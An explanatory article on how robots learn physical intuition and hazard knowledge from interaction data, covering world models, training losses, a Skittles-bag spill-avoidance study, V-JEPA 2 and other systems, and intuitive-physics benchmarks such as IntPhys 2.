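# How robots learn physical intuition and hazard knowledge from interaction data

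## What physical intuition and hazard knowledge are

Physical intuition, which psychologists call intuitive physics, is the ability to foresee roughly what objects will do. For example, people expect a cup pushed past the edge of a table to fall and a full bag held upside down to empty. Hazard knowledge is the ability to tell which of those outcomes would hurt someone or damage something. People pick up most of both without studying mechanics or reading a safety manual. A robot can try to do something similar by training a model on records of its actions and what followed. In *Learning to Poke by Poking*, Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) had a robot poke objects on a table more than 100,000 times to learn how they move, and likened this to the seemingly aimless play of infants.

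### A robot arm and an open bag of sweets

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that had to handle an opened bag of Skittles sweets on a table without spilling any. If the gripper lifts the bag by its open end, the sweets stay in. If it pulls the closed end up sharply, they pour out. It can 

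safely move the bag from side to side by the closed end if it goes slowly. Whether the sweets spill therefore depends on the combination of grip, direction and speed.

The task is simple enough to show every part of a learning robot. An *observation* is what the robot senses at one moment. In this task, it consists of an image from a camera that watches the scene, an image from a camera on the robot's wrist, and the robot's sense of its own position. The cameras record 15 times a second. An *action* is the command the robot carries out next. In a later study of the same task, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), an action consists of seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to turn it, and one to open or close it.

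The *task policy* chooses actions to complete the task. It can be a neural network that imitates human demonstrations or a person steering the arm by remote control. A task policy may do its job well without containing any information about spilling. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately built one like this from 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so nothing could fall out. With an open bag, the resulting policy spilled sweets in about 73% of 15 runs.

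*Interaction data* are recordings of what a robot sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. The team collected 1,300 recordings with the Skittles bag: 1,000 of random movements, 150 in which the arm grasped the bag without a spill, and 150 in which it picked up the bag and caused a spill. A model can learn from such recordings by *self-supervised learning*. It predicts the next observation, or a compressed version of it, from the observations and the action up to that point, and a training procedure corrects the model against what the robot recorded. This step needs no human labels because the recording already contains the next observation.

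The result is a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will follow from the present situation and a chosen action. World models of this kind mostly avoid predicting from raw pixels. They first compress the observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that stands for the situation. In the team's simulations the list had 544 entries, while a single camera image of 128 by 128 pixels has about 49,000 colour values. Two functions do the work:

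$$z_t \sim \mathcal{E}(z_t \mid \hat{z}_t, o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} \sim p(\hat{z}_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ combines the new observation $o_t$ with the latent state $\hat{z}_t$ that the model predicted for this moment to produce the latent state $z_t$. The transition model $p$ predicts the next latent state from $z_t$ and the action $a_t$. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from a distribution", which allows for more than one possible future. Some world models predict only a single future.

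The cameras show the bag but not where the sweets lie inside it, so the model has to predict a spill from how the bag looks and moves.

### Intuitive physics in people

People can usually see at a glance whether a stack of dishes will topple or a badly packed grocery bag is about to tear, as Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) point out in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*. These judgments are quick, approximate expectations about which objects support or touch each other, what a container will keep in, and what will fall. We hold them with varying degrees of certainty. *When it all falls down* gives the example of a pen rolling across a table, which we expect to drop off the edge, though we know it may stop just short.

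Some physical intuition appears very early. Babies cannot report what they expect, so psychologists look for signs of surprise. They show an infant a possible event and a similar but impossible one, and measure how long the infant looks at each. *Associations of Prenatal Exposure to Phthalates with Measures of Cognition* describes an automated version for infants of about four and a half months. The infant sits on a parent's lap and watches short videos. In one, a gloved hand slides a box along the floor, places it against a wall and briefly lets go. In the other, the hand places the box against the wall in mid-air and lets go, and the box stays there. An infrared eye tracker follows the infant's gaze, and the parent wears dark glasses and keeps silent to avoid influencing the infant.

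Infants tend to look longer at objects that float or seem to pass through each other. What that means is less clear. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes the mental processes behind the longer looks as "hotly debated": infants may hold real expectations about objects, or some feature of the display may simply catch their eye. An experiment by Stahl and Feigenson, which *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* summarises, favours real expectations. Infants of 11 months who had watched an object break a rule of support, solidity or continuity afterwards explored that object more than infants who had watched an ordinary event, and they were more likely to learn something new about it. But *Pupillometric VoE paradigm*, which used the size of the pupil as the sign of surprise, found expectations about hidden objects at 18 months and no evidence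 of them at 10. Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017), in *Mind Games*, take a middle position that fits this mixed record: young infants know a good deal about the physical world, but their knowledge is incomplete, partly wrong, and develops over several years. (Researchers have since put machines through the same kind of surprise test.)

To explain adults' physical intuition, Battaglia and colleagues proposed that the mind contains an "intuitive physics engine" that works roughly like the software that moves objects in a video game. It starts with a rough picture of the scene and applies simple physical rules in short time steps to predict where things will end up. Because nobody sees a scene exactly, it runs several times from slightly different starting points, and the spread of results gives a rough estimate of how likely each outcome is.

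Their main test used towers of ten blocks. Thirteen people saw 60 towers, six times each, and rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether each would fall. The researchers ran the same towers through two computer models. One used the exact position of every block and applied no force except gravity, friction and collisions. The other, uncertain model shifted the blocks at random by about a fifth of their shorter side and allowed for a force about as strong as a light tap. People's average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the uncertain model and only at 0.64 with the exact one (1 would be perfect agreement). Measured against exact physics, people were right only 66% of the time, but their errors followed a pattern. For example, one delicately balanced tower would have stood, but both people and the uncertain model rated it among the least stable because almost any small change would bring it down.

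This mistake is fairly useful for safety, because a tower that a slight disturbance would topple is worth avoiding even if an exact calculation predicts that it will stand.

The account held up on harder questions. When Battaglia and colleagues asked people which of two colours of block would mostly fall off a table if someone bumped it from a given side, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.86. The variation in people's answers suggests that they run only about three to seven mental simulations before deciding.

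People might make physical judgments by remembering similar cases instead of running a simulation. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, a later account by several of the same researchers, concede that a weighted average of only 50 remembered collisions can match human judgments of which of two colliding objects is heavier. They doubt that memory could explain judgments about stacks of blocks, which come in far too many arrangements. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* also leaves open the possibility that people reason from a small set of general rules. People also make well-known mistakes, such as believing that a ball leaving a curved tube will keep curving. Smith and colleagues suspect that these mistakes come from a separate, more abstract kind of reasoning, because the experiments that produce them typically use diagrams or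 ask for explanations of principles. That may be right, but it also sets aside some of the evidence that is hardest for the simulation theory to explain.

Unlike rigid blocks, a bag of sweets is a soft container full of loose pieces. The closest evidence from people is in *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, which models a liquid as many small particles and notes preliminary evidence that the same approach captures people's judgments about sand.

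Smith and colleagues write the mental engine as $s_{t+1} \sim \Phi(s_t)$, which takes the present state and gives a range of possible next states. The transition model in a robot's world model is very similar, but it also takes the robot's action as input. The important difference is where the physics comes from. Battaglia and colleagues used an existing physics program with the mechanics built in and gave it a list of objects with their shapes and masses, while the robot with the Skittles bag had to learn its physics from 1,300 recordings.

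### Harm, hazard and risk

Predicting that sweets will land on the table is different from judging that they shouldn't. Safety engineers take their established terms for that judgment from ISO 12100, the international standard on the safety of machinery. The draft second edition (ISO, 2025) defines *harm* as "physical injury or damage to health", a *hazard* as a "potential source of harm", and *risk* as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) quotes the same definitions from the previous edition.

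A kettle of boiling water beside the bag of sweets is a hazard. If the arm knocks it over, ISO calls that a hazardous event, and the scald that may follow is the harm. The risk depends on how likely the scald is and how bad it would be, so it is much lower when nobody is in the kitchen, even though the kettle is just as hot.

Strictly read, the standard does not cover spilled sweets, because its scope excludes damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. A note adds that the same method of assessment can be used for such damage too, and an ISO machinery standard (1999) counted damage to property as harm. Work on robot learning needs this wider sense, in which a hazard is a possible source of harm to people, to property or to the robot itself. Nakamura and colleagues list spilled sweets and toppled objects among their safety hazards. They measured both parts of risk by recording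 how often a run spilled even a single Skittle and, separately, what share of the bag came out. The policy that had learned from sealed bags spilled often, and when it did, it frequently lost around 85% of the sweets.

A hazard is different from a failed task, but people easily confuse them because "failure" can mean either. A robot that closes its gripper on empty air has failed at its task without causing harm, while one that lifts a bag but knocks over a kettle with its elbow has completed its task and may have scalded someone. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* separates these cases by sorting every run into one of three groups: Fail if there is a spill, Stall if nothing spills but the robot never lifts the bag, and Success if it lifts the bag without a spill.

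The distinction also shows up in results. In a simulated task, Nakamura and colleagues had a robot pick up a green block that stood closely between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The task policy had trained with a reward for lifting the green block and a penalty for toppling a red one. Over 50 runs, the robot lifted the green block cleanly in 64% and knocked over at least one red block in 36%. No run ended with the green block unlifted and both red blocks standing. According to the researchers, the robot had learned to lift the block even when that meant toppling a neighbour, which the penalty evidently wasn't enough to prevent. A score that counted only lifts would have made the robot look much better than it was.

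### Three abilities that can come apart

To handle the bag safely, a robot needs to predict what its actions will do, identify which predicted outcomes are harmful, and recognize when its predictions are unreliable. It can have any one of these abilities without the others.

A robot has to predict a hazard early enough to prevent it. Once the arm has yanked the closed end of an open bag of sweets upwards, the sweets will fall out even if the robot slows down or turns the bag, although all of them are still inside. A robot that only watched for sweets on the table would notice the spill too late to stop it.

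A robot cannot learn which outcomes are harmful from recordings alone. Recordings show what happened next, which is all that self-supervised learning requires, but nothing in a picture of scattered sweets marks the spill as bad. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the visible spills in their recordings by hand.

The remaining ability is knowing when a prediction cannot be trusted. The same team's robot lacked it, as tests with different bags showed. The team had trained its safety system only on a red Skittles bag on a wooden table. The system still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth over the table. But when they tried three kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery, it failed to prevent spills with two of them. They hypothesise that the encoder could still recognise a bag of sweets, but the transition model had not been trained on how this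 kind of bag moves. The safety system did not estimate how reliable the world model's predictions were, and the researchers name the study of such uncertainties as future work.

### Writing the rules by hand

Instead of having robots learn safety limits, people can state them in advance as a number, a formula or a sentence. This works very well for some hazards. In another simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, a small vehicle had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. They defined a collision as $(p^x)^2 + (p^y)^2 < 0.5^2$, where $p^x$ and $p^y$ are the vehicle's position relative to the obstacle's centre. Anyone can read and check this definition before the vehicle moves.

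The researchers judge that even if the position of every Skittle were known, it would be extremely difficult to write down which states count as a spill and how the arm, bag, sweets and table act on one another. Their system avoids this difficulty by learning from data, but they acknowledge that it can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict, so some of its training data has to show things going wrong. They also acknowledge that, in practice, the system has no formal assurance that it will work.

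## Training a robot to predict the outcomes of its actions

Training has five steps. The robot carries out the first, then a computer program repeats the other four on small batches of recordings, usually until the predictions stop improving.

1. *Record.* The robot observes $o_t$, carries out action $a_t$ and observes $o_{t+1}$.
2. *Encode.* The encoder $E$ compresses both observations into latent states, $z_t = E(o_t)$ and $z_{t+1} = E(o_{t+1})$.
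3. *Predict.* The transition model $P$ receives $z_t$ and $a_t$ and outputs a prediction $\hat{z}_{t+1}$. It does not receive $z_{t+1}$.
4. *Compare.* The program measures how far the prediction lies from $z_{t+1}$.
5. *Correct.* The program adjusts the numbers inside the model slightly, in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

The error in step 4 is the *loss*. A transition model is also called a *forward model*, and its loss is

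$$L_{\text{fwd}} = \lVert P(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \rVert$$

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. If the model predicts (0.5, 0.2) and the recorded values are (0.4, 0.6), the absolute differences add up to a loss of 0.5. Some researchers add up squared differences instead, which gives 0.17 here. The choice of distance affects what the model predicts when several outcomes are possible.

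An *inverse model* works in the other direction. It receives the latent states before and after an action and estimates which action the robot took:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = -\log G(a_t \mid E(o_t), E(o_{t+1}))$$

Here $G$ is the probability the inverse model assigns to the action the robot took. The loss is about 0.2 when $G$ is 80% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

### Why a predictor can collapse

If training adjusts both the encoder and the transition model, it can reduce the forward loss to zero without learning anything useful, a failure called *representation collapse*. For example, the encoder could turn every image into the same list of numbers, such as all zeros, whether the bag is full, tipped over or empty. The transition model would then make correct predictions by always outputting that list.

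To remedy this, Agrawal and colleagues proposed training an inverse model on the same latent states. If these are all zeros, the inverse model can predict the robot's action only from how common each action is. If the robot pokes equally often in 36 directions, the model has a one in 36 chance of predicting the right one, and the loss stays at about 3.6. Training can lower the loss only by putting information about the scene back into the latent states.

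A fixed encoder also prevents collapse. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used an existing image encoder, DINOv2, and trained only the transition model. Because training never changes the encoder, it cannot make the task easier by changing the prediction targets. Agrawal and colleagues considered a similar approach in 2016, but doubted that features learned for recognising objects would suit a robot that has to move them. The later results suggest that they were too pessimistic, although DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images rather than through the object-recognition training they had in mind.

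The fixed encoder still has to be trained, and internet video has no recorded actions for training an inverse model. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) instead hid patches of each video and trained a model to predict the latent states of the hidden patches. They took the target states from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights were a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights and were never updated directly to reduce the loss.

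Latent states can avoid collapse and still omit information that matters for safety. To infer a push, an inverse model may need the bag's position before and after, but it probably doesn't need information about whether the bag is open. With a fixed encoder, the information kept depends on the encoder's earlier training. If the encoder discards the difference between an open bag and a sealed one, training the transition model cannot recover it.

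### Learning to Poke by Poking

The robot in the 2016 experiment was a two-armed Baxter with a camera and a table in front of it. It poked objects for more than 400 hours, around the clock and without supervision, in a wooden arena whose walls kept them from falling off. One to three objects from a set of 16 lay on the table at a time. For each poke, the robot picked a random point on an object, a random direction and a random length, moved its finger through that point, and stored the images from before and after. It used a depth camera during collection to find points on the objects, because completely random pokes would mostly have hit air.

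Agrawal and colleagues then trained both models together on the loss $L_{\text{inv}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{fwd}}$. They chose to predict latent states because predicting every pixel of the next image is hard and mostly unnecessary. If someone pushes a glass jar off a table, predicting that it will break is much easier and more useful than predicting what each piece will look like.

The researchers tested the robot by giving it a picture of the goal. The inverse model compared this picture with the current camera image and output a poke. The robot made the poke, took a new picture and repeated the process up to ten times. Each training pair showed only the small movement from a single poke, but the robot still moved a Nutella bottle from the training set and a red cup of an unfamiliar shape to goals much further away. It could not move an object around an obstacle because it planned only one poke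 at a time, so it pushed the obstacle along too.

To test how much physics the robot had learned, the researchers compared it with a simple hand-written program that located the object and poked it towards the goal. Over long distances, this program brought objects about as close to the goal as the joint model did, since a series of inaccurate pokes can still reach the goal eventually. The learned models were better at turning an object to the right angle with a single poke, which suggests that they had learned something about shape. Even so, the researchers call the robot's performance on final angles unsatisfactory.

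The forward model helped mainly when data were scarce. In a simulation with 10,000 or 20,000 examples, training the forward and inverse models together worked better than training the inverse model alone, but with 100,000 examples the two methods did equally well. The robot never used its forward model to choose a poke. The researchers left that for future work, and most later systems use a forward model to choose actions.

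### Choosing an action with a forward model

Suppose a robot has to push a closed bag of sweets from (0, 0) to (30, 10), a point 30 cm to the right and 10 cm further away. To keep the arithmetic short, the latent state in this example is just the bag's two coordinates, and the robot considers only four pushes. Its forward model predicts that they will move the bag by (10, 0), (15, 0), (14, 5) and (0, 15).

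The robot predicts where each push would leave the bag and calculates how far that is from the goal. The diagonal push has the closest predicted position, (14, 5), which is 16.8 cm from the goal, so the robot makes that push. The bag drags a little and stops at (11, 4) instead. The robot takes a new picture and repeats the process from there.

| Push | Predicted distance to goal, first round | Second round | Third round |
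|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 22.4 cm | 10.8 cm | **2.8 cm** |
| Right, long | 18.0 cm | 7.2 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Diagonal | **16.8 cm** | **5.1 cm** | 6.7 cm |
| Away | 30.4 cm | 21.0 cm | 15.3 cm |

The second diagonal push also falls short and leaves the bag at (22, 8). In the third round the short push to the right is best, and the bag stops at (30, 8), 2 cm from the goal. If the robot had planned all its pushes at the start, it would have made two diagonal pushes, expecting the bag to end up 2 cm from the goal, and left it more than 8 cm away. Engineers call this cycle of planning, acting and planning again *model predictive control*, and the new picture in each cycle keeps the errors from building up.

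Predicting the outcome of every possible action is practical only when there are few of them. In *DensePhysNet*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) had their robot compare 16 push directions at four speeds, which took 64 predictions per push. Planning three pushes ahead this way would take 262,144. Robots whose actions vary continuously usually sample actions instead, often with the *cross-entropy method*, which draws random actions, keeps those with the best predicted results, draws new ones close to them, and repeats. Zhou and colleagues also tried following the slope of the predicted error towards better actions, but sampling worked better.

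This procedure chooses actions only by how close their predicted outcome is to the goal. A robot lifting an open bag of sweets would jerk the closed end if the predicted position was nearest the goal, because the calculation doesn't penalize spills.

### From predicted pictures to latent states

Visual foresight, which Finn and Levine presented in 2017, predicts the future camera images that each candidate action would produce. Its advantage is that people can look at the predictions. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, generating images takes a lot of computing, and a planner may need thousands of predictions for each movement.

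Dreamer, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, predicts latent states. It is *recurrent*, meaning that it carries information from step to step, so something visible in an earlier image can still affect later predictions. Dreamer also trains a task policy on sequences the model generates. This moves computation into training, so the robot doesn't have to search through candidate actions each time it moves. During training, Dreamer reconstructs camera images from its latent states, which prevents collapse but again requires computation. It also predicts the task's reward. Zhou and colleagues object that predicting reward ties the world model to one task, and that a model trained on data from its own improving policy is accurate only for behavior close to that policy's.

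Their own method, DINO-WM, is designed to avoid both drawbacks. It divides each image into patches, represents every patch with DINOv2's features and predicts the features of the next image from the last few images and actions. It needs neither rewards nor reconstructed images. A separate decoder can turn the predictions into pictures for people to look at, but performance got worse when the researchers let the decoder's errors influence the predictor's training. They tested the method in six environments. In one, an arm has to gather scattered particles into a square, which is fairly close to the problem of loose sweets. On their hardest tasks, they report success rates 45% better on average than earlier work.

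Assran and colleagues applied the same idea to real robots. They trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a transition model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. Each clip lasted four seconds, with four images a second, and each action was the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening between two images. Besides the ordinary forward loss, they used a second loss on predictions that started from the model's own earlier predictions, which trained it to handle some of its own errors.

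They then used the model on two arms in laboratories that did not appear in the training data. For comparison, they tested Octo, a task policy that imitates demonstrations, and Cosmos, a model from Nvidia that generates video. They adapted both to the same collection of robot recordings. In the laboratory where they tested all three, the success rates over ten trials per task were:

| System | Reach a position | Grasp a cup | Grasp a box | Move a cup | Move a box |
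|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Cosmos | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The difference in speed is just as large. On the same graphics card, Cosmos took four minutes to choose one action from 800 predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to make 8,000, so each prediction was about 150 times faster. Neither model is fast enough for a robot to catch a bag that has started to tip. At these speeds, moving a cup takes roughly five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and over an hour with Cosmos.

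These results depended on a lot of human help. For the moving tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked, because the model has to infer from the image alone which way is "left" for the robot. They had the robot plan only one step ahead, because longer plans accumulate errors and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with each added step.

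By 2026, another class of systems, *world-action models*, produced both the prediction and the action. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Unified Robot Learning* that an ordinary *vision-language-action model* maps camera images and an instruction to actions and may not predict their consequences. *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, an article in The Decoder, reports on a survey by Wang and colleagues of about a hundred papers on world-action models. Some of these models, such as UniPi, first generate a video of the task and then use a second model to extract the movements from it. Others, such as DreamZero, generate the future images and the movement in parallel.

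The main attraction of these models is that they can also learn from videos of people doing everyday things, without recorded actions. Whether watching is enough to learn physics is a separate question. The models are also still slow. DreamZero makes about seven predictions a second, while ordinary robot controllers run at around fifty. According to The Decoder, the survey found no controlled comparison of the different designs, so it's hard to say which is best.

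### Which actions to record

A forward model can only learn about actions that appear in its recordings. Random actions cover a wide range, but many of them are uninteresting. As a compromise, each time Xu and colleagues' robot tried a type of action on an object, it halved the chance of choosing that combination again. Robots can also explore by choosing actions whose outcomes their model cannot yet predict well, which resembles curiosity.

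Human demonstrations contain more useful behaviour, such as complete grasps, but cover fewer alternatives. For example, Assran and colleagues limited each planned movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in their recordings. A planner makes this problem worse because it searches for the action with the best predicted result and may find one whose prediction is wrong. *World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that predictions for actions far from those in the data can look coherent but still get cause and effect wrong.

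Demonstrations can mislead in a less obvious way when the person reacts to something the recording leaves out. *Counterfactual World Models* (Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun, 2026) gives the example of a skipper who feels the current and steers against it, while a camera records the steering but not the current. Similarly, if a person slows down whenever they feel the bag of sweets slipping, the recordings will link slow movements with slipping, and a model could wrongly predict that moving slowly makes the bag slip. Random actions avoid this because they do not depend on anything the operator noticed.

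The Skittles recordings combined random movements with grasps and deliberate spills. The spills were meant to help the robot learn which outcomes are harmful.

### One predicted future or several

Suppose a certain pull on the bag spills 20 sweets half the time and none the other half. A model that must predict a single number and is trained on squared error does best by predicting 10, although exactly 10 sweets never spill. Its average squared error is then 100, compared with 200 if it always predicts 0 or always predicts 20. Balestriero and colleagues prove that, in general, training on squared error leads a model to predict the average outcome for each situation and action. In latent space, the average of an upright bag and a spilled one may not correspond to any real state of the bag.

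Training a model to minimize absolute error is no safer, because the model learns to predict the median outcome. If the pull spills sweets only one time in twenty, it will predict no spill. V-JEPA 2-AC is trained on absolute error, but it predicts thousands of abstract features, where the effect is harder to see.

A model can instead predict a range of possible futures, so the robot can sample several and check how many end badly. This takes more computation because each candidate action needs many predictions. A single predicted future is often good enough for reaching a goal, but it seems a poor choice for avoiding harm, because harmful outcomes tend to be rare and an average or middle value hides them.

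### Learning what a camera cannot see

Sometimes the same push has different results because the objects differ in ways that are not visible. For example, two boxes may look identical when one holds feathers and the other holds metal. The robot cannot tell which is which from a single image, so it has to use the history of its actions and their results.

Xu and colleagues built DensePhysNet to predict the outcomes of a robot's actions. Their robot slid objects across a table with fast pushes and rolled a cylinder down a ramp into them. They chose these actions because an object pushed slowly moves with the finger and stops when the finger stops, whatever the object is made of. When an object leaves the finger at a known speed, the distance it slides depends on friction but not on mass, so a collision is needed to reveal the mass.

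The model took a depth image and an action as input and predicted how every pixel would move. It was not given any object's mass or friction. It carried a memory from one interaction to the next, and the researchers later tested whether that memory contained these properties. In simulation, they used three materials that looked identical. A simple classifier identified the material from the memory 88% of the time after slides and collisions, and 69% of the time after slides alone. Its accuracy from appearance was 34%, about the same as guessing. A small test on a real robot gave similar figures.

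Estimates of the exact values were rougher. For objects weighing between 110 and 200 grams, the average error in mass was about 13 grams after both kinds of interaction. After slides alone it was about 28 grams, worse than always guessing the middle of the range. This is good evidence that the choice of actions determines which properties a robot can learn. The memory also helped with planning. When the robot first tried to slide a plastic box full of metal balls to a target, it pushed too weakly, but after two interactions it pushed harder.

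In the earlier example, the model predicted that the bag would stop at (14, 5), but it stopped at (11, 4). The robot took a new picture and carried on without using the information in that error. Balestriero and colleagues use that information to answer a *counterfactual* question: where would the bag have ended up if the robot had chosen a different push at that moment? *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that such a question changes only the decision and keeps everything else about the event the same.

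An ordinary forward model cannot answer it, even with unlimited data. The robot never makes two different pushes in the same event, so its recordings do not show whether a bag that slid unusually far under one push would also have done so under another. Balestriero and colleagues prove that two worlds can produce identical recordings and still disagree about this. Their solution is to assume that the hidden influence would have shifted the outcome by the same amount:

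$$\hat{z}_{t+1}(a') = z_{t+1} + P(z_t, a') - P(z_t, a_t)$$

The rule starts with the observed outcome and adds the predicted difference in outcome between the other action $a'$ and the one the robot took. For the long push to the right, this gives (11, 4) + (15, 0) − (14, 5) = (12, −1). Control engineers have long used similar corrections, but the proof of when the rule works with a learned model is new.

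Treating the hidden influence's effect as independent of the action works when the two act as separate forces and the time step $h$ is short. Each force alone moves the object by an amount proportional to $h$. The action can change the hidden force's effect only by first moving the object, which takes time, so ignoring this change causes an error proportional to $h^2$. The ideal case is a boat in a steady current, because the current has the same effect wherever the boat moves.

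The rule fails when the hidden influence scales the action's effect. If the bag is on a slight slope that shifts it by (−3, −1) whatever the robot does, the answer above is exactly right. But if the bag is heavy and travels only four-fifths as far as predicted, the rule gives wrong answers for pushes of very different strength. With no push, for example, it predicts a movement of (−3, −1), as if the untouched bag had slid backwards.

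Balestriero and colleagues tested this approach in simulators. On four of them, including a robot hand and a liquid-carrying task, the corrected predictions explained 86–96% of the variation in what would have happened, compared with 38–46% for the same models without the correction. A reference predictor with the simulator's exact physics but no information about the hidden disturbance explained only about half. After each event, the corrected model also identified which action would have reached the goal in that event, and was right 35–69% of the time, compared with 14–23% for a planner with the perfect simulator but no information about the outcome.

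The corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one when a simulated motor fault scaled the command. It also failed on a pushing task where the disturbance could determine whether the pusher touched the block, and even exact physics did not help on that task. Carrying the correction over to later movements helped if the disturbance stayed the same, but reduced success by 4–15 percentage points when there was no disturbance.

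In the bag of sweets example, an unknown weight hanging from a freely moving arm fits the method's assumptions, but sweets that pile up against the opening and suddenly tumble out probably do not. Recordings alone are not enough to confirm that the rule is safe to use on a new robot. Someone has to know how the disturbance acts, simulate it, or try two actions while the disturbance stays the same.

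## Testing whether the predictor has learned physics

A world model can predict new recordings with a small error even if it has learned very little physics. In most recordings, nearly everything in the picture stays where it was a moment earlier. A model that always predicts "no change" is therefore close to right most of the time, so researchers need tests that it would fail.

One test shows the model something impossible, such as sweets passing through the closed end of a bag, and checks whether its prediction error rises. If it does, the model has learned a regularity, such as that solid objects don't pass through each other. The test only involves observation, so a model that passes may still be unable to predict the effects of a robot's actions.

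To test whether a model has learned physics, researchers replay a recorded series of actions in it and measure how far the predicted motion is from the real motion. They can also test two actions from the same starting situation, such as slowly lifting a bag by its open end and pulling hard on its closed end, and check whether the model correctly predicts how the results differ. A robot needs that difference to choose between actions. If its model predicts the same half-empty bag for both, the robot has no basis for choosing the gentle lift.

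### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists infer an infant's surprise from how long it looks. For a model, researchers use "surprise" as a technical term for prediction error. The model predicts the latent states of the later frames in a short video clip, typically 16 to 32 frames long, from the earlier ones. Surprise is the distance between the predicted and observed latent states, as in the training loss.

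The program repeats this throughout the video. The researchers then compare two videos that differ only in that one contains an impossible event. The model gets the pair right if the impossible video has the higher surprise. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Garrido and colleagues (2025) used this procedure on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA had learned from ordinary videos and had not been trained on the test. It was right 98% of the time on IntPhys, an older collection of simple computer-generated scenes. That looks like strong evidence that a model can learn basic physics from video.

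Some of the same researchers then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and, in many cases, a moving camera. The videos cover four principles: objects continue to exist while hidden, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and do not pass through one another.

The scenes come in sets of four, which prevents a model from scoring well with a simple shortcut. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick blocks the path, the ball should bounce off, and rolling straight through is impossible. If there is no brick, the ball should roll straight on, and a sudden change of direction is impossible. A model that assigns high surprise to any change of direction gets the second case right and the first wrong, so it scores 50%.

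Three people rated each video for plausibility, and the researchers used the majority rating. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the older test and on the 344 hardest new videos, which the researchers held back for a final test.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 56.1% |
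| People | not given | 92.4% |

V-JEPA scored only slightly better than guessing on IntPhys 2, so its near-perfect score on IntPhys evidently depended on the simplicity of the scenes. The model may still have learned some physics. Objects go out of sight in all the IntPhys 2 videos, often for longer than in earlier tests, and a model that processes a short stretch at a time may lose track of them. The cause hardly matters for a robot with a bag of sweets, because the sweets are out of sight from the start and a model that loses track of hidden objects will be bad at predicting spills.

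These scores date from August 2025, and at least one later figure is much higher. *GEOPHYS* (2026) reports 93.3% on IntPhys 2 for a combination of several video models that are good at different kinds of violation. This does not show that machines have caught up with people, because the models had both videos of a pair and only had to pick out the impossible one, while people rated each video by itself. The score also depends on how the models' answers are combined. *GEOPHYS* uses majority votes and a rule it calls "OR". Under the most generous kind of OR rule, which gives credit whenever any one model is right, four models guessing at random would score about 94%. Meta keeps the correct answers for the held-out videos private, so teams have to submit theirs to its *Leaderboard*, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

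A predictor may give the correct answer for a reason unrelated to physics, because a slight difference in shadow or texture between two videos can raise the total prediction error. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) therefore measures surprise in three ways: over everything after the impossible event begins, only during the event, and only in the part of the image where the event happens. If a ball vanishes behind a screen but the extra error comes from the wallpaper, the third measure will reveal this because it leaves out the wallpaper.

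Passing the test also doesn't prove that a model has captured real physics. According to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), the test assumes that if a model has captured real physics, its surprise should be lower for possible videos than for impossible ones. This may well be true, but a model could also pass because it has learned that things rarely vanish, without having learned how far a pushed box slides.

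*LeWorldModel* (2026) ran the same test on a model meant for control. It moved objects to random places in the middle of recordings from three simulated environments, and the model's surprise was consistently higher at those moments than in the unaltered recordings. These jumps are very crude violations of physics, though. The mistakes that matter for the bag are much smaller, such as predicting that the sweets will stay in for half a second longer than they do. A spill also violates no law of physics, so surprise at impossible events cannot show whether a model can predict a spill.

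### Replaying real actions in a model

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of seven world models with real recordings. In the recordings, human hands and two types of robot moved fruit, hung up towels, and opened and closed drawers. The human hands and one type of robot also poured coloured water. The recordings made under human control each lasted about two minutes, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them failed. The gripper closed without grasping anything, a towel fell, or water landed on the table.

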